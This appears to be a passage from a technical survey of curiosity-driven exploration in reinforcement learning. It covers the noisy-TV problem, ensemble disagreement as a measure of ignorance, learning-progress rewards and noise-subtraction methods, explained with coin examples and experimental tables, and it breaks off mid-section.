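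These tests were severe because the agents had no task reward to draw them away and the noise was always one action away. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through mazes to rob banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent using inverse-model features learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Most of the other methods seemed relatively unaffected, although they did not explore especially well either.

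### A grid that is half noise

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several older rewards in an environment where they could measure exactly what each agent had learned. The agent moved around a 30-by-30 grid of cells, each displaying 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern never changed in the left half of the grid, while in the right half every visit produced a new random pattern. The agent started in the noisy half, next to the boundary, and took 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the world model's average error on the 450 learnable cells, over five runs.

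The error here is the square root of the summed squared pixel errors. A model that predicts one half for every pixel has an error of 7.07 on any cell. No model can do better on average in the noisy half, but the error can fall to zero in the learnable half.

| Intrinsic reward | Final error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
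| RND, given the displayed pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable cells. It spent 11 percent of its time among them early in training and almost none by step 15,000. An agent that moved randomly did much better, partly because the grid had no walls and the agent started beside the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang note that random movement would work far less well in a maze.

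The result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the count-based agent's high error to the time it spent on noisy cells, since a count-based reward falls at the same rate whether or not a cell is learnable. But late in training this agent spent more of its time in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, and its error was still more than twice as high. The order in which it visited the cells may also have mattered, because the world model trained on one observation at a time.

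The two versions of RND differed only in their input. When the predictor received the displayed pattern, every visit to a noisy cell gave it a new pattern, and the agent became trapped. When it received the agent's position, noisy cells became familiar as quickly as the others. Position worked because the designers knew it contained no noise, but an agent that learns from a camera has no noise-free input unless someone supplies it.

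## Ensemble disagreement as an estimate of ignorance

An agent whose inputs are all noisy can still leave a noisy screen if it can estimate how much of its prediction error comes from ignorance. For a coin, Bayes' rule provides the estimate, because the only unknown is a single number, the probability of heads. A neural network's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small image classifier may have 4 million of them. The exact posterior assigns a probability to every combination of weights, so computing it requires comparing how well each combination fits the data. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be 10 to the power of 4 million combinations.

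Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that the usual approximations to this posterior are often hard to scale, reduce accuracy or have only a weak Bayesian justification. Many practitioners instead use a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The practitioner trains several networks of the same design on the same data and varies only the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. In a bootstrap ensemble, each network also trains on its own random resample of the data. Each trained network, or member, stands in for one generator drawn from the posterior, and all members count equally.

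The split of predictive entropy carries over directly. If N members give the predictions p₁ to p_N, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + disagreement.

The average entropy of the members is the estimate of noise, and the disagreement is the estimate of ignorance.

### Three networks and a coin

Suppose three networks predict a coin's chance of heads from a photograph of it. Their training data includes thousands of flips of a fair coin but none of a bent one.

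| Photograph | Predictions | Total entropy (bits) | Noise estimate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Bent coin | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Bent coin, other networks | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The method works in the first two rows. In the last row, the networks have no data on the bent coin but happen to make the same prediction, so the method counts all the uncertainty as noise. Since the data do not determine the predictions for a bent coin, the result depends on the networks' design and training procedure.

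Small ensembles also tend to underestimate ignorance, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. The ignorance term for the unknown coin is 0.279 bits before any flips. If the members were random draws from the flat prior, their disagreement would average only 0.148 bits with two members, 0.194 with three and 0.254 with ten.

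The source of the variation between members also matters. Suppose each member is a single number fitted to the flips of the unknown coin, so it equals the share of heads in its data. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the predictions of bootstrap members have a variance of 0.0025, very close to the exact posterior variance of 0.0024. After a single head, however, every resample consists of that head, so all the members predict heads with certainty and their variance is zero, while the exact posterior variance is 1/18. Members that train on the same flips and differ only in their starting points all reach the same share of heads, so they never disagree, even when there are few flips.

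### Rewarding disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, turned the spread among members into an intrinsic reward. Their agent trained five forward models, each with its own initial weights and its own resample of the agent's experience. For an observation x and an action a, the reward was the variance of the models' predictions:

r(x, a) = (1/N) Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖².

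The next observation does not appear in the formula, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. The reward should also fade at a noisy source, because models trained on squared error all converge on the average outcome, which for the fair coin is 1/2. Prediction error stays at 1/4 per flip, but the variance among bootstrap members falls to about 0.0025 after 100 flips and 0.000025 after 10,000.

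Pathak and colleagues first checked this with images of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always another 0, while after a 1 it was a random digit from 2 to 9. After long training, prediction error still gave a higher reward for the 1s, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits. In the maze with a remote-controlled television, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

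They also tried the method on a robot arm facing a table of objects. After 700 practice interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67 percent of its attempts, compared with 17 percent for random actions and 1 percent for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The comparison with the prediction-error agent does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two agents also learned differently. Disagreement can be differentiated with respect to the action, so the agent rewarded for disagreement could adjust its policy directly, while the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.

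*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) uses disagreement to plan several steps ahead. Its agent, MAX, simulates possible futures with an ensemble and heads for those in which the members' predictions conflict. The reward is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, so predicted noise cancels out. MAX was tested on a chain of 50 states in which the actions "left" and "right" had swapped effects in about half the states. It tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two other agents, which reacted to novelty only after finding it, had covered 40 percent of the transitions after 60 episodes. With a source of randomness at the left end of the chain, MAX slowed down but kept exploring.

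*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to camera images with an agent called Plan2Explore. The agent compresses each image into a short list of features, and five small models predict the features of the next image. It trains its exploration policy entirely on imagined sequences. After exploring without any task, it received reward functions for tasks such as walking and flipping. Across 20 tasks, it outperformed earlier agents that had explored without rewards, and it nearly matched an agent that had received task rewards throughout.

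Sekar and colleagues derive their reward from expected information gain by assuming that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The members' average entropy is then constant, so only the spread of their predicted means matters. If the noise does vary, this reward stays high for longer at noisier sources. After n observations of a source with noise variance σ², the variance across the members' predictions is about σ²/n, so a source with 100 times the noise variance needs 100 times as many observations before its reward falls to the same level. Expected information gain itself does not have this problem, because for Gaussian noise it is about ½ log(1 + 1/n) regardless of σ².

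A reward that fades in theory can therefore still attract an agent for a long time. This may partly explain why, in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests on Super Mario Bros., random pixels hampered the ensemble more than photographs did.

### Guarantees for information gain

These methods came without a proof that the bonus disappears. In 2025, Caron and colleagues proved that it does for information gain itself. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus bell-shaped noise, and that the posterior concentrates on the true function and noise level as data accumulate. Under these assumptions, the information gain from a further observation tends to zero. The agent's total reward therefore tends to the task reward, so the bonus does not permanently distort what the agent learns to do.

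Caron and colleagues also give a rate for Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions. With d input dimensions and smoothness α, the bonus shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2 + d/α)). For α = 1, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and 4,096 times as much in ten. The rate is for an agent that collects its data passively, and they note that an agent choosing its own observations may be able to do better.

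The proof covers ensembles only if they behave like a posterior that concentrates on the truth, which nobody has shown in general. The experiments did use ensembles, however. In one, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version the random disturbances were the same everywhere, and in another they were larger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. While the car acted at random, the ensemble's estimate of information gain fell towards zero in both versions, whereas prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above it. Caron and colleagues then let the agent plan with each reward and counted how many of 20 runs reached the goal within 1,000 steps:

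| Reward used in planning | Same noise everywhere | Noise varies by state |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

Agents that used the same rewards without planning never reached the goal in that time. In simulated mazes, planning without the bonus did not help much, so the improvement came from combining the two. On a 50-state chain, Gaussian processes did only slightly better than ensembles, although their posteriors have a much firmer basis. Ensembles can therefore guide exploration well in small environments, at least when the noise is moderate.

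### Dropout and random priors

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so some researchers get varied predictions from a single network instead. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, researchers keep switching off units at random after training and treat repeated predictions for the same input as if they came from different members of an ensemble.

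The spread of these predictions does not always shrink as data accumulate. For example, a network might have one weight, w, and a switch that is on half the time, so that it predicts w when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. If it trains on flips of the fair coin with squared error, the best w is 1/2, so it predicts 1/2 half the time and 0 the other half. The variance of these predictions is 1/16 after a hundred flips and still 1/16 after a million, when there is nothing left to learn about the coin.

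Larger networks can learn to compensate for the units that dropout switches off. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that the spread from dropout fell with more training images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But dropout does not guarantee this decrease. When Pathak and colleagues replaced their ensemble with dropout in Atari games with sticky actions, the agent did worse.

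An ensemble can have the opposite problem and disagree too little where there are no data. Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed randomized prior functions as a remedy in 2018. Each member is the sum of two networks, one that learns and one with random weights that never change. Training fits the sum to the data. For familiar inputs, the learning network cancels out the effect of the fixed one, so the members agree. The bent coin is unfamiliar, so the learning networks haven't been trained to cancel out the fixed ones, which keep the members' predictions apart. The designer chooses how much the fixed networks vary, just as a Bayesian chooses a prior. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), this line of work shows that ensemble members become true posterior samples if their initial weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored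 to it. Ordinary deep ensembles don't meet these conditions.

### Why larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks, and separately networks with dropout, while varying the number of units and the number of training images. On MNIST, disagreement fell as the networks grew, although larger networks might be expected to disagree more because they can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, disagreement dipped for large networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak. They named this dip the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

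The dip hurt performance on a common test of uncertainty measures, which checks whether the measure is higher for unfamiliar images than for new images of the familiar kind. For large networks with little data, disagreement did worse than chance at telling photographs of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 photographs, though it worked well when large networks had plenty of data. This is worrying for exploration, because an agent with a large world model has very little data at the start, when it most needs to know where to look.

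Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation based on averaging. Suppose we divide a large ensemble into groups and treat each group's average as a single prediction. The total disagreement is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. As the groups grow, their averages converge, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero even though the ignorance remains as disagreement within them. For example, individual draws from the unknown coin's flat prior have a variance of 1/12, but averages of 100 draws have a variance of only 1/1,200.

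Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers, and suggests that a wide network may act as a group of smaller ones whose outputs it averages internally. Splitting large networks into parts recovered some of the lost disagreement, which supports this idea, but Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible. As networks trained on MNIST became wider, their disagreement fell, but it separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better. An agent that only needs to know which of two places it understands less well could therefore still use disagreement that has collapsed in absolute size.

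### Young's two theorems

Young proves that ensemble disagreement can overestimate or underestimate ignorance, depending on how the networks train. Young also argues that more data of the same kind cannot always reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the results about ensembles do not depend on this claim.

The first theorem concerns training that has a single best solution. Suppose a bent coin has a chance of heads of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and nobody has flipped it. An agent's ignorance about the first flip is 0.531 bits. In an ensemble of true posterior samples, about half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, so their disagreement would match the agent's ignorance. Now suppose each network instead trains on many simulated coins of both types and learns to predict the first flip. The prediction with the lowest average surprisal is 1/2, so every well-trained network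 gives 1/2 and the disagreement is zero. Each network has already averaged over the two types of coin, much like one of Kirsch's groups.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on an equivalent problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true ignorance stayed at 0.531 bits, so the estimate got worse with training. The theorem applies most directly to networks trained across many tasks to adapt to a new one. The forward models in the exploration experiments each learned a single environment, so they are closer to the situation in the second theorem.

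That theorem concerns networks with more weights than data, which can fit the data perfectly in many ways. Young analyses a linear model, where the calculation is exact. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, and in all other directions they keep their random initial values. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is

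α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions the data do not cover. For an agent whose prior over the true weights has standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble's estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is 100 times too small, and with the values reversed it is 100 times too large. Simulations with 60 weights and 20 data points matched the formula closely.

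In this linear example, the factor ‖Px‖² is the same in the formulas for ensemble disagreement and exact posterior variance, so both rank inputs in the same order, whatever the scale of the initial weights. An agent that seeks the highest disagreement would therefore make the same choice as one that seeks the highest posterior variance. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than the agent's ignorance is true here only of the size of the disagreement. The rankings match because the prior treats all directions alike, and they may not match for deep networks.

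### What a few members cannot express

Some errors come from having a finite number of members. If each member of a three-member ensemble is certain of heads or certain of tails, their disagreement is 0 bits when all three agree and 0.918 bits when they split two to one. Values in between are possible only if some member is uncertain of the outcome.

Christensen and colleagues mapped all such impossible combinations. All of them have a noise estimate below 1/N bits for an ensemble of N members, which is 0.1 bits for ten members. They proved where the boundary lies for two outcomes and conjectured that a similar rule holds for more.

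The limit matters most when predictions are confident. Suppose an agent believes a coin is two-headed with probability 299/300 and two-tailed with probability 1/300. The total entropy is 0.032 bits, all of it from ignorance. A three-member ensemble can match this total, for example if two members are certain of heads and one gives heads a probability of 0.99. But its noise estimate is then 0.027 bits, when the true value is zero, and its disagreement is only 0.005 bits. No other set of three predictions with the same total entropy has greater disagreement.

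According to Christensen and colleagues, this partly explains why disagreement collapses in large networks, which tend to make very confident predictions. In their tests on image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights, disagreement's share of total entropy fell to about 20 percent as the networks grew, but rose when they added members to the ensemble. The noise estimate often detected unfamiliar images better than disagreement did, so in practice the two numbers did not cleanly separate noise from ignorance.

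### Shared errors and the case for ensembles

Adding members to an ensemble does not help if they all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in a position paper that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete for this reason. They trained a ten-member ensemble on a curve that oscillated rapidly with almost no noise on the left and was smooth but noisy on the right. All the members smoothed over the oscillations in a similar way. Each member also estimated the noise, and its estimate included its own errors in fitting the curve. The ensemble therefore gave a high estimate of noise and a low estimate of ignorance on the left, where there was most to learn.

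An exploring agent that cannot yet learn a complicated pattern may mistake it for noise and stop exploring it. This is the reverse of the noisy television problem, in which an agent keeps watching static because it cannot predict it.

Jiménez and colleagues identify a second omission. A deep ensemble trains on only one sample of data, but its networks would have learned something different from another sample from the same source. To measure the full variation, the researchers trained networks on 20 separate datasets with 10 random starts each. The ordinary ensemble captured only the part due to the random starts, and bootstrap ensembles also missed some of the variation. Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. Young's second theorem shows that the estimates are not always lower bounds, because large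 initial weights can push disagreement above the true ignorance.

Jain and Bates defend deep ensembles from a frequentist standpoint, which judges a method by how its results would vary over repeated samples. They prove that the ratio of a bootstrap ensemble's disagreement to the exact mutual information tends to 1 as data accumulate. For the unknown coin, their formula gives about 0.721/n bits after n flips, or 0.0072 bits after 100 flips, which is close to the exact value.

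They then divided the bootstrap estimate into parts due to resampling the data and to random starts, in four tasks involving photographs, skin lesions and news articles. On average, the resampling part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the random-start part. An ordinary deep ensemble captured most of the random-start part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. These figures imply that it recovered roughly 54 to 78 percent of the bootstrap estimate. On this evidence, the data variation that Jiménez and colleagues found missing is real but usually smaller than the variation due to random starts.

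The experiments suggest, however, that the networks tested do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a correct model class with a single best setting of the weights. If training always found that setting, random starts would make no difference, as with the one-number coin models, and all the disagreement would come from resampling. In the experiments, random starts mattered more than resampling. Jain and Bates call the assumptions tenuous for deep networks.

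They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce predictive uncertainty more than collecting more data would. If so, more computation could remove part of the disagreement without any new observations, and an agent rewarded for disagreement may seek data it does not need.

### Using disagreement to explore

Ensemble disagreement is most reliable for choosing between observations. It tends to be high where the ensemble has little data and to fall where it has a lot, including at simple sources of noise. An agent can tolerate errors in the scale of the disagreement as long as it ranks observations in roughly the right order. That ranking is least reliable for large networks with little data and for noise sources that keep producing new images.

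Deciding when to stop exploring is harder, because it depends on the size of the estimate. If an ensemble supplied the information gain that BayesExp compares with its threshold, large networks could make the agent stop too early, and large initial weights could make it explore for too long.

It is reasonable to investigate further when the networks disagree strongly, but low disagreement is weak evidence that nothing remains to be learned, because the networks can share the same errors. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for shared errors separately, using data that the networks did not train on. This check can reveal large errors, but a single measurement cannot show whether they come from noise or from a pattern that all the networks have missed.

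## Learning progress and learned estimates of noise

Measuring a model's error again after more training can help distinguish noise from a pattern the model has missed. If the error has fallen, part of it was due to ignorance. Some designers therefore reward learning progress, the fall in an agent's prediction error, instead of the error itself. Others train the agent to predict how noisy each observation will be and subtract the predicted noise from its reward. Neither method needs a posterior over generators.

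An example with two coins shows how these rewards behave. One coin is fair and the other is two-headed. The agent doesn't know either coin's bias and at first predicts heads with probability 1/2 for both. A good reward should fade quickly for the fair coin but last for the two-headed coin until the agent has learned to predict heads.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's version, compression progress, compares the number of bits that two models need to encode everything the agent has observed:

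reward = bits with the old model − bits with the new model.

A model that always predicts 1/2 needs 100 bits to record 100 flips of either coin. No model can be expected to shorten the fair coin's record, so that coin offers no progress. For the two-headed coin, a model that starts with a flat prior and updates after every flip needs only 6.7 bits, which is progress of 93.3 bits. The count should include the bits that describe the model. Otherwise a large network could earn a reward by memorising the fair coin's past flips without getting better at predicting the next one.

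Encoding the whole history again after every update is expensive. Bhaskara and Wang tested a cheaper reward based on Schmidhuber's early work, which uses only the latest observation:

r = error before training on it − error after training on it.

This version can bring back the noisy television problem. Suppose the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome. When the fair coin lands heads, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45, a reward of 0.05. The next flip may undo the change, but the agent gets a reward for that too. The reward is always a tenth of the prediction error, so the fair coin yields an average of 0.05 per flip forever, while the two-headed coin's reward shrinks by a tenth with each flip.

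In Bhaskara and Wang's half-noisy grid, the agent with this reward spent only 32 percent of its time among the learnable cells late in training. Its world model ended up less accurate than that of an agent moving at random.

It is safer to measure progress on observations the model has not yet trained on. The same update lowers the expected squared error on a new flip by 0.0475 for the two-headed coin and raises it by 0.0025 for the fair one.

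Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used separate measurements in a reward for robots in 2007. As Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) explain in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, it divides the robot's possible sensor readings and movements into regions and estimates how fast the error is falling in each:

r(region) = average error in an earlier period − average error in a later period.

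The agent needs the averages because measurements of progress are noisy. Suppose an agent already knows that a coin has a 0.9 chance of heads. Its squared error is 0.01 after heads and 0.81 after tails, so the averages for two successive sets of ten flips typically differ by about 0.1, although there is nothing left to learn. If the agent counts increases in error as progress too, or ignores them, these differences do not cancel and the agent keeps earning reward from noise. With sets of 1,000 flips, the typical difference falls to about 0.01, but the agent takes much longer to notice real progress.

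### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, adapted the idea to agents that see images, citing evidence that people track their own learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring or LPM, adds an error model g to the world model. The error model learns to predict the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the world model would make after a given observation o and action a. The reward is

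r = g(o, a) − log(mean squared error of the current world model).

The agent calculates the reward before the world model trains on the new observation. If the previous and current versions of the world model both predict a 0.5 probability of heads for the fair coin, both squared errors are 0.25 and the reward is zero. If the previous version predicted 0.5 for the two-headed coin and the current one predicts 0.9, the squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01, and the reward is ln 25, or about 3.2.

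The logarithm gives equal percentage reductions in error the same reward, so a fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 counts as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Noise also cancels only on average. For the coin with a known 0.9 chance of heads, the reward is 0.44 after heads and −3.96 after tails.

Hou and colleagues first tested LPM on the noisy digits used earlier to test ensembles. Its rewards for the predictable and the random digits both fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random digits a higher reward. A third method, EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving the random digits higher rewards.

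In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, LPM visited the most states of any method when one wall displayed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action brought up random photographs (1,340). Without noise, EDT visited slightly more states than LPM, 1,276 against about 1,269. LPM visited more states with the noisy wall than without it, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large.

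The researchers also tested a simulated car in a valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many it visited. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the percentage of bins visited, with the spread over five runs in brackets:

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
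|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 (9.1) | 67.0 (14.6) |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 (2.0) | 61.0 (5.0) |
| EDT | 82.2 (13.6) | 53.5 (10.5) |
| EME, another episodic bonus | 89.2 (3.4) | 32.5 (11.3) |
| RND | 45.5 (14.5) | 28.0 (10.1) |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 (12.3) | 13.2 (4.6) |
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9 (5.1) | 12.8 (3.2) |

LPM's coverage fell the least when noise was added, but four other methods had higher coverage without noise. Its six-point lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is small compared with the spread between runs. Some of the losses are also unrelated to curiosity, because an agent that used the extra action at random would waste half its moves.

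On three Atari games, each with and without a noisy action, LPM had the best score in four of the six cases. EME led in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

### What the theorem about LPM proves

Hou and colleagues describe LPM's reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more informative observations always earn more. Their theorem proves less than this. It assumes that the log-likelihood of the data is −c times the log of a model's squared error, plus a constant, where c is positive. The reward in the theorem is the average log error over the agent's prior minus the log error of the best-fitting model. Hou and colleagues then prove that

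r ≥ information gain / c,

and that, under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. A lower bound and agreement at zero do not fix the order of the values in between.

The reward can even rank observations in the wrong order by information gain. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure of one hypothesis and makes an observation that is four times as probable under the only alternative. It gains 0.035 bits of information and receives a reward of 1.98/c. Another agent gives two hypotheses equal weight and makes an observation that is eight times as probable under one of them. It gains 0.497 bits but receives only 1.5/c. The first agent receives about a third more reward for a fourteenth of the information.

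The theorem also averages over all the models in a prior. The actual method uses one previous model and averages its errors over past observations, so even the lower bound does not directly apply to it.

### How much remains to be learned

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, rewards the progress that the agent can still make. They start with a reward that sums, after each update, the changes in error on all past observations. Over a whole run without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel, so each visit contributes the model's error at the time of the visit minus its error on the same observation at the end of training.

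The agent cannot know this final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

r = current error − critic's estimate of the final error.

For the fair coin, the error is 0.5 and the critic's estimate of the final error should approach 0.5, so the reward fades. For the two-headed coin, the final error is zero, so an accurate critic would give a reward of 0.5 at first, and the reward would fall as the model learns.

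The critic trains on the errors that remain just after each update. On the noisy cells of the grid, its estimate came within 5 percent of the correct value by step 400 of 35,000. On the learnable cells, the estimate rose for about 500 steps before it fell, so the method at first counted some of the model's epistemic uncertainty as noise.

| Intrinsic reward | Final error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half, late in training |
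|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the latest observation | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network as critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise levels | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The neural critic made learning faster because it used what it learned about one cell to estimate others in the same row or column. The model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 25,300 when the critic treated every cell separately. The final errors were close, even though one agent spent more than twice as much of its late training in the learnable half. Time spent away from noise is therefore an imperfect measure of how well an agent explores. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method only in this grid.

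### Consistent changes in the weights

Blad and colleagues look for progress in the model's weights. Training calculates a gradient for each observation, which gives the direction and strength of the change it calls for in every weight. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. If a model is learning a pattern, successive gradients tend to agree and momentum builds up, whereas gradients from noise point in different directions and largely cancel. Their reward, gradient-momentum coupling or GMC, is

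r = (1/√d) Σ |gᵢmᵢ / sᵢ|,

where d is the number of weights, gᵢ the gradient for weight i and mᵢ its momentum. The scale sᵢ is normally the average squared gradient, but has a minimum that depends on the size of the weight.

For example, a model might have one weight, its predicted chance of heads. With the two-headed coin, every early gradient is −0.5, so the momentum is also −0.5, the scale is 0.25 and the reward is 1. The reward disappears as the prediction approaches 1. With the fair coin, the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5 in random order. With the averaging period that Blad and colleagues used, the momentum is typically about 0.009, which gives a reward of about 0.018. This small reward does not fade, so the agent will slightly prefer the fair coin once it has learned everything.

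Blad and colleagues saw such a preference in their experiments. An agent chose which of several groups of images a classifier would train on. In the learnable condition, each image had a fixed label that the classifier could memorise. In the noisy condition, labels were partly random in three of the four groups. The table shows the average loss over the whole of training, relative to choosing groups at random, so lower is better:

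| Reward for choosing a group | Learnable digits | Learnable photographs | Noisy digits | Noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Change in the group's average error | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| GMC | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Rewarding prediction error worked best when everything was learnable and worst when there was noise. Rewarding the change in average error, a simple version of the 2007 robot reward, was robust to noise but made the agent's choices swing back and forth. GMC was also robust to noise but did little better than choosing at random.

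GMC was more useful in MiniGrid mazes of two to six rooms. The agent saw only what was in front of it, so turning revealed things the model could not have predicted. In the largest maze, an agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse-model features spent most of its steps turning and did little better than one with no curiosity reward. When Blad and colleagues kept the same features but replaced the error with GMC, the agent solved that maze.

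### Forgetting and slow learning

A neural network can lose what it learned about one place while it trains on another. If the agent then returns to the first place, its error is high again, and it earns a second reward for relearning the same thing. An agent could alternate between two places indefinitely, collecting rewards for progress without ever knowing both at once. This cannot happen to an ideal Bayesian agent, because it forgets nothing.

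Bhaskara and Wang criticise older rewards for ignoring damage to earlier learning, and their full objective penalises it. But the objective counts every visit separately. After k visits to a place, forgetting it lowers the reward by k times the rise in error, while returning and relearning it raises the reward by k + 1 times the same amount, so each cycle of forgetting and relearning still produces a net reward. Counting each distinct observation once would remove this gain.

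Slow learning causes the opposite mistake. Blad and colleagues note that a model's error can stay level for a long time before suddenly falling, or can rise temporarily on the way to a better solution. While the error is level, a reward based on changes in error is zero, just as it is for noise.

GMC is meant to detect changes in the weights that do not yet show up in the error, but the experiments did not test this. It also postponed the groups that were improving slowly. In one run of the experiment with a different assignment of images, it visited a group briefly while that group's error was falling fast, left, and returned once there was little left to learn from the other groups. Returning was easier because the agent had an incentive to keep sampling every group, whereas an agent in a maze might have no reason to go back.

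### Subtracting predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' aleatoric mapping agent does not have to wait for improvement. It predicts both the average of the next observation, μ, and the variance around that average, v. When the observation y arrives, the reward is

r = (y − μ)² − wv,

added up over all the pixels, where w sets the size of the deduction. Suppose that w is 1 and v starts near zero, so both coins initially earn about 1/4. The fair coin's reward fades as v rises to 1/4, and the two-headed coin's fades as μ rises to 1. The agent is therefore attracted to noise until it has learned how large the noise is.

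The deduction also depends on how the network trains. It minimises

(y − μ)² / v + b log v,

where b is another setting. For a source with noise variance σ² whose average the agent has learned, the best v is σ²/b, so the reward settles at σ²(1 − w/b). Noise cancels only if w equals b. The results for different settings in Super Mario Bros. fit this calculation:

| w | b | Calculated reward for noise | Distance reached with a noisy action available |
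|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.8σ² | 451 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 516 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 814 |
| 2 | 1 | −σ² | 715 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −19σ² | 641 |

The method needed a larger deduction in MiniGrid, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute to the environment's sparse observations. When the noisy action was available and w was 1, raising b from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states visited from 92 to 5. This sensitivity may help explain why the method did so poorly in Hou and colleagues' car experiment.

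With suitable settings, noise hardly affected the agent in MiniGrid, and the agent outperformed every competing method in the noisy versions of Mario and Space Invaders. Without noise, RND and inverse-model features did better than the agent in those two games. In Bank Heist, where an agent could trap itself by repeatedly leaving and re-entering the maze, the agent explored well in four of five runs. It found that the police would not chase it if it robbed no banks. In the fifth run, it stopped exploring.

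Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may subtract more than noise, and that its estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places. The network can also treat epistemic uncertainty as noise, as the ensemble members did when they smoothed over a rapidly oscillating curve. This would remove the reward before the agent has learned a difficult pattern.

### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

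*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) examines how well an agent can explain an outcome after seeing it. Someone who loses a bet on a die roll could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die landed on a number they had not bet on. If they know the rules of the game, this explains the loss completely, and another bet would teach them nothing about the rules.

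In their method, one network looks at the situation x, the action a and the outcome x′, and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable. A second network, f, uses x, a and z to reconstruct the outcome. The reward is a weighted sum of the averages of two terms:

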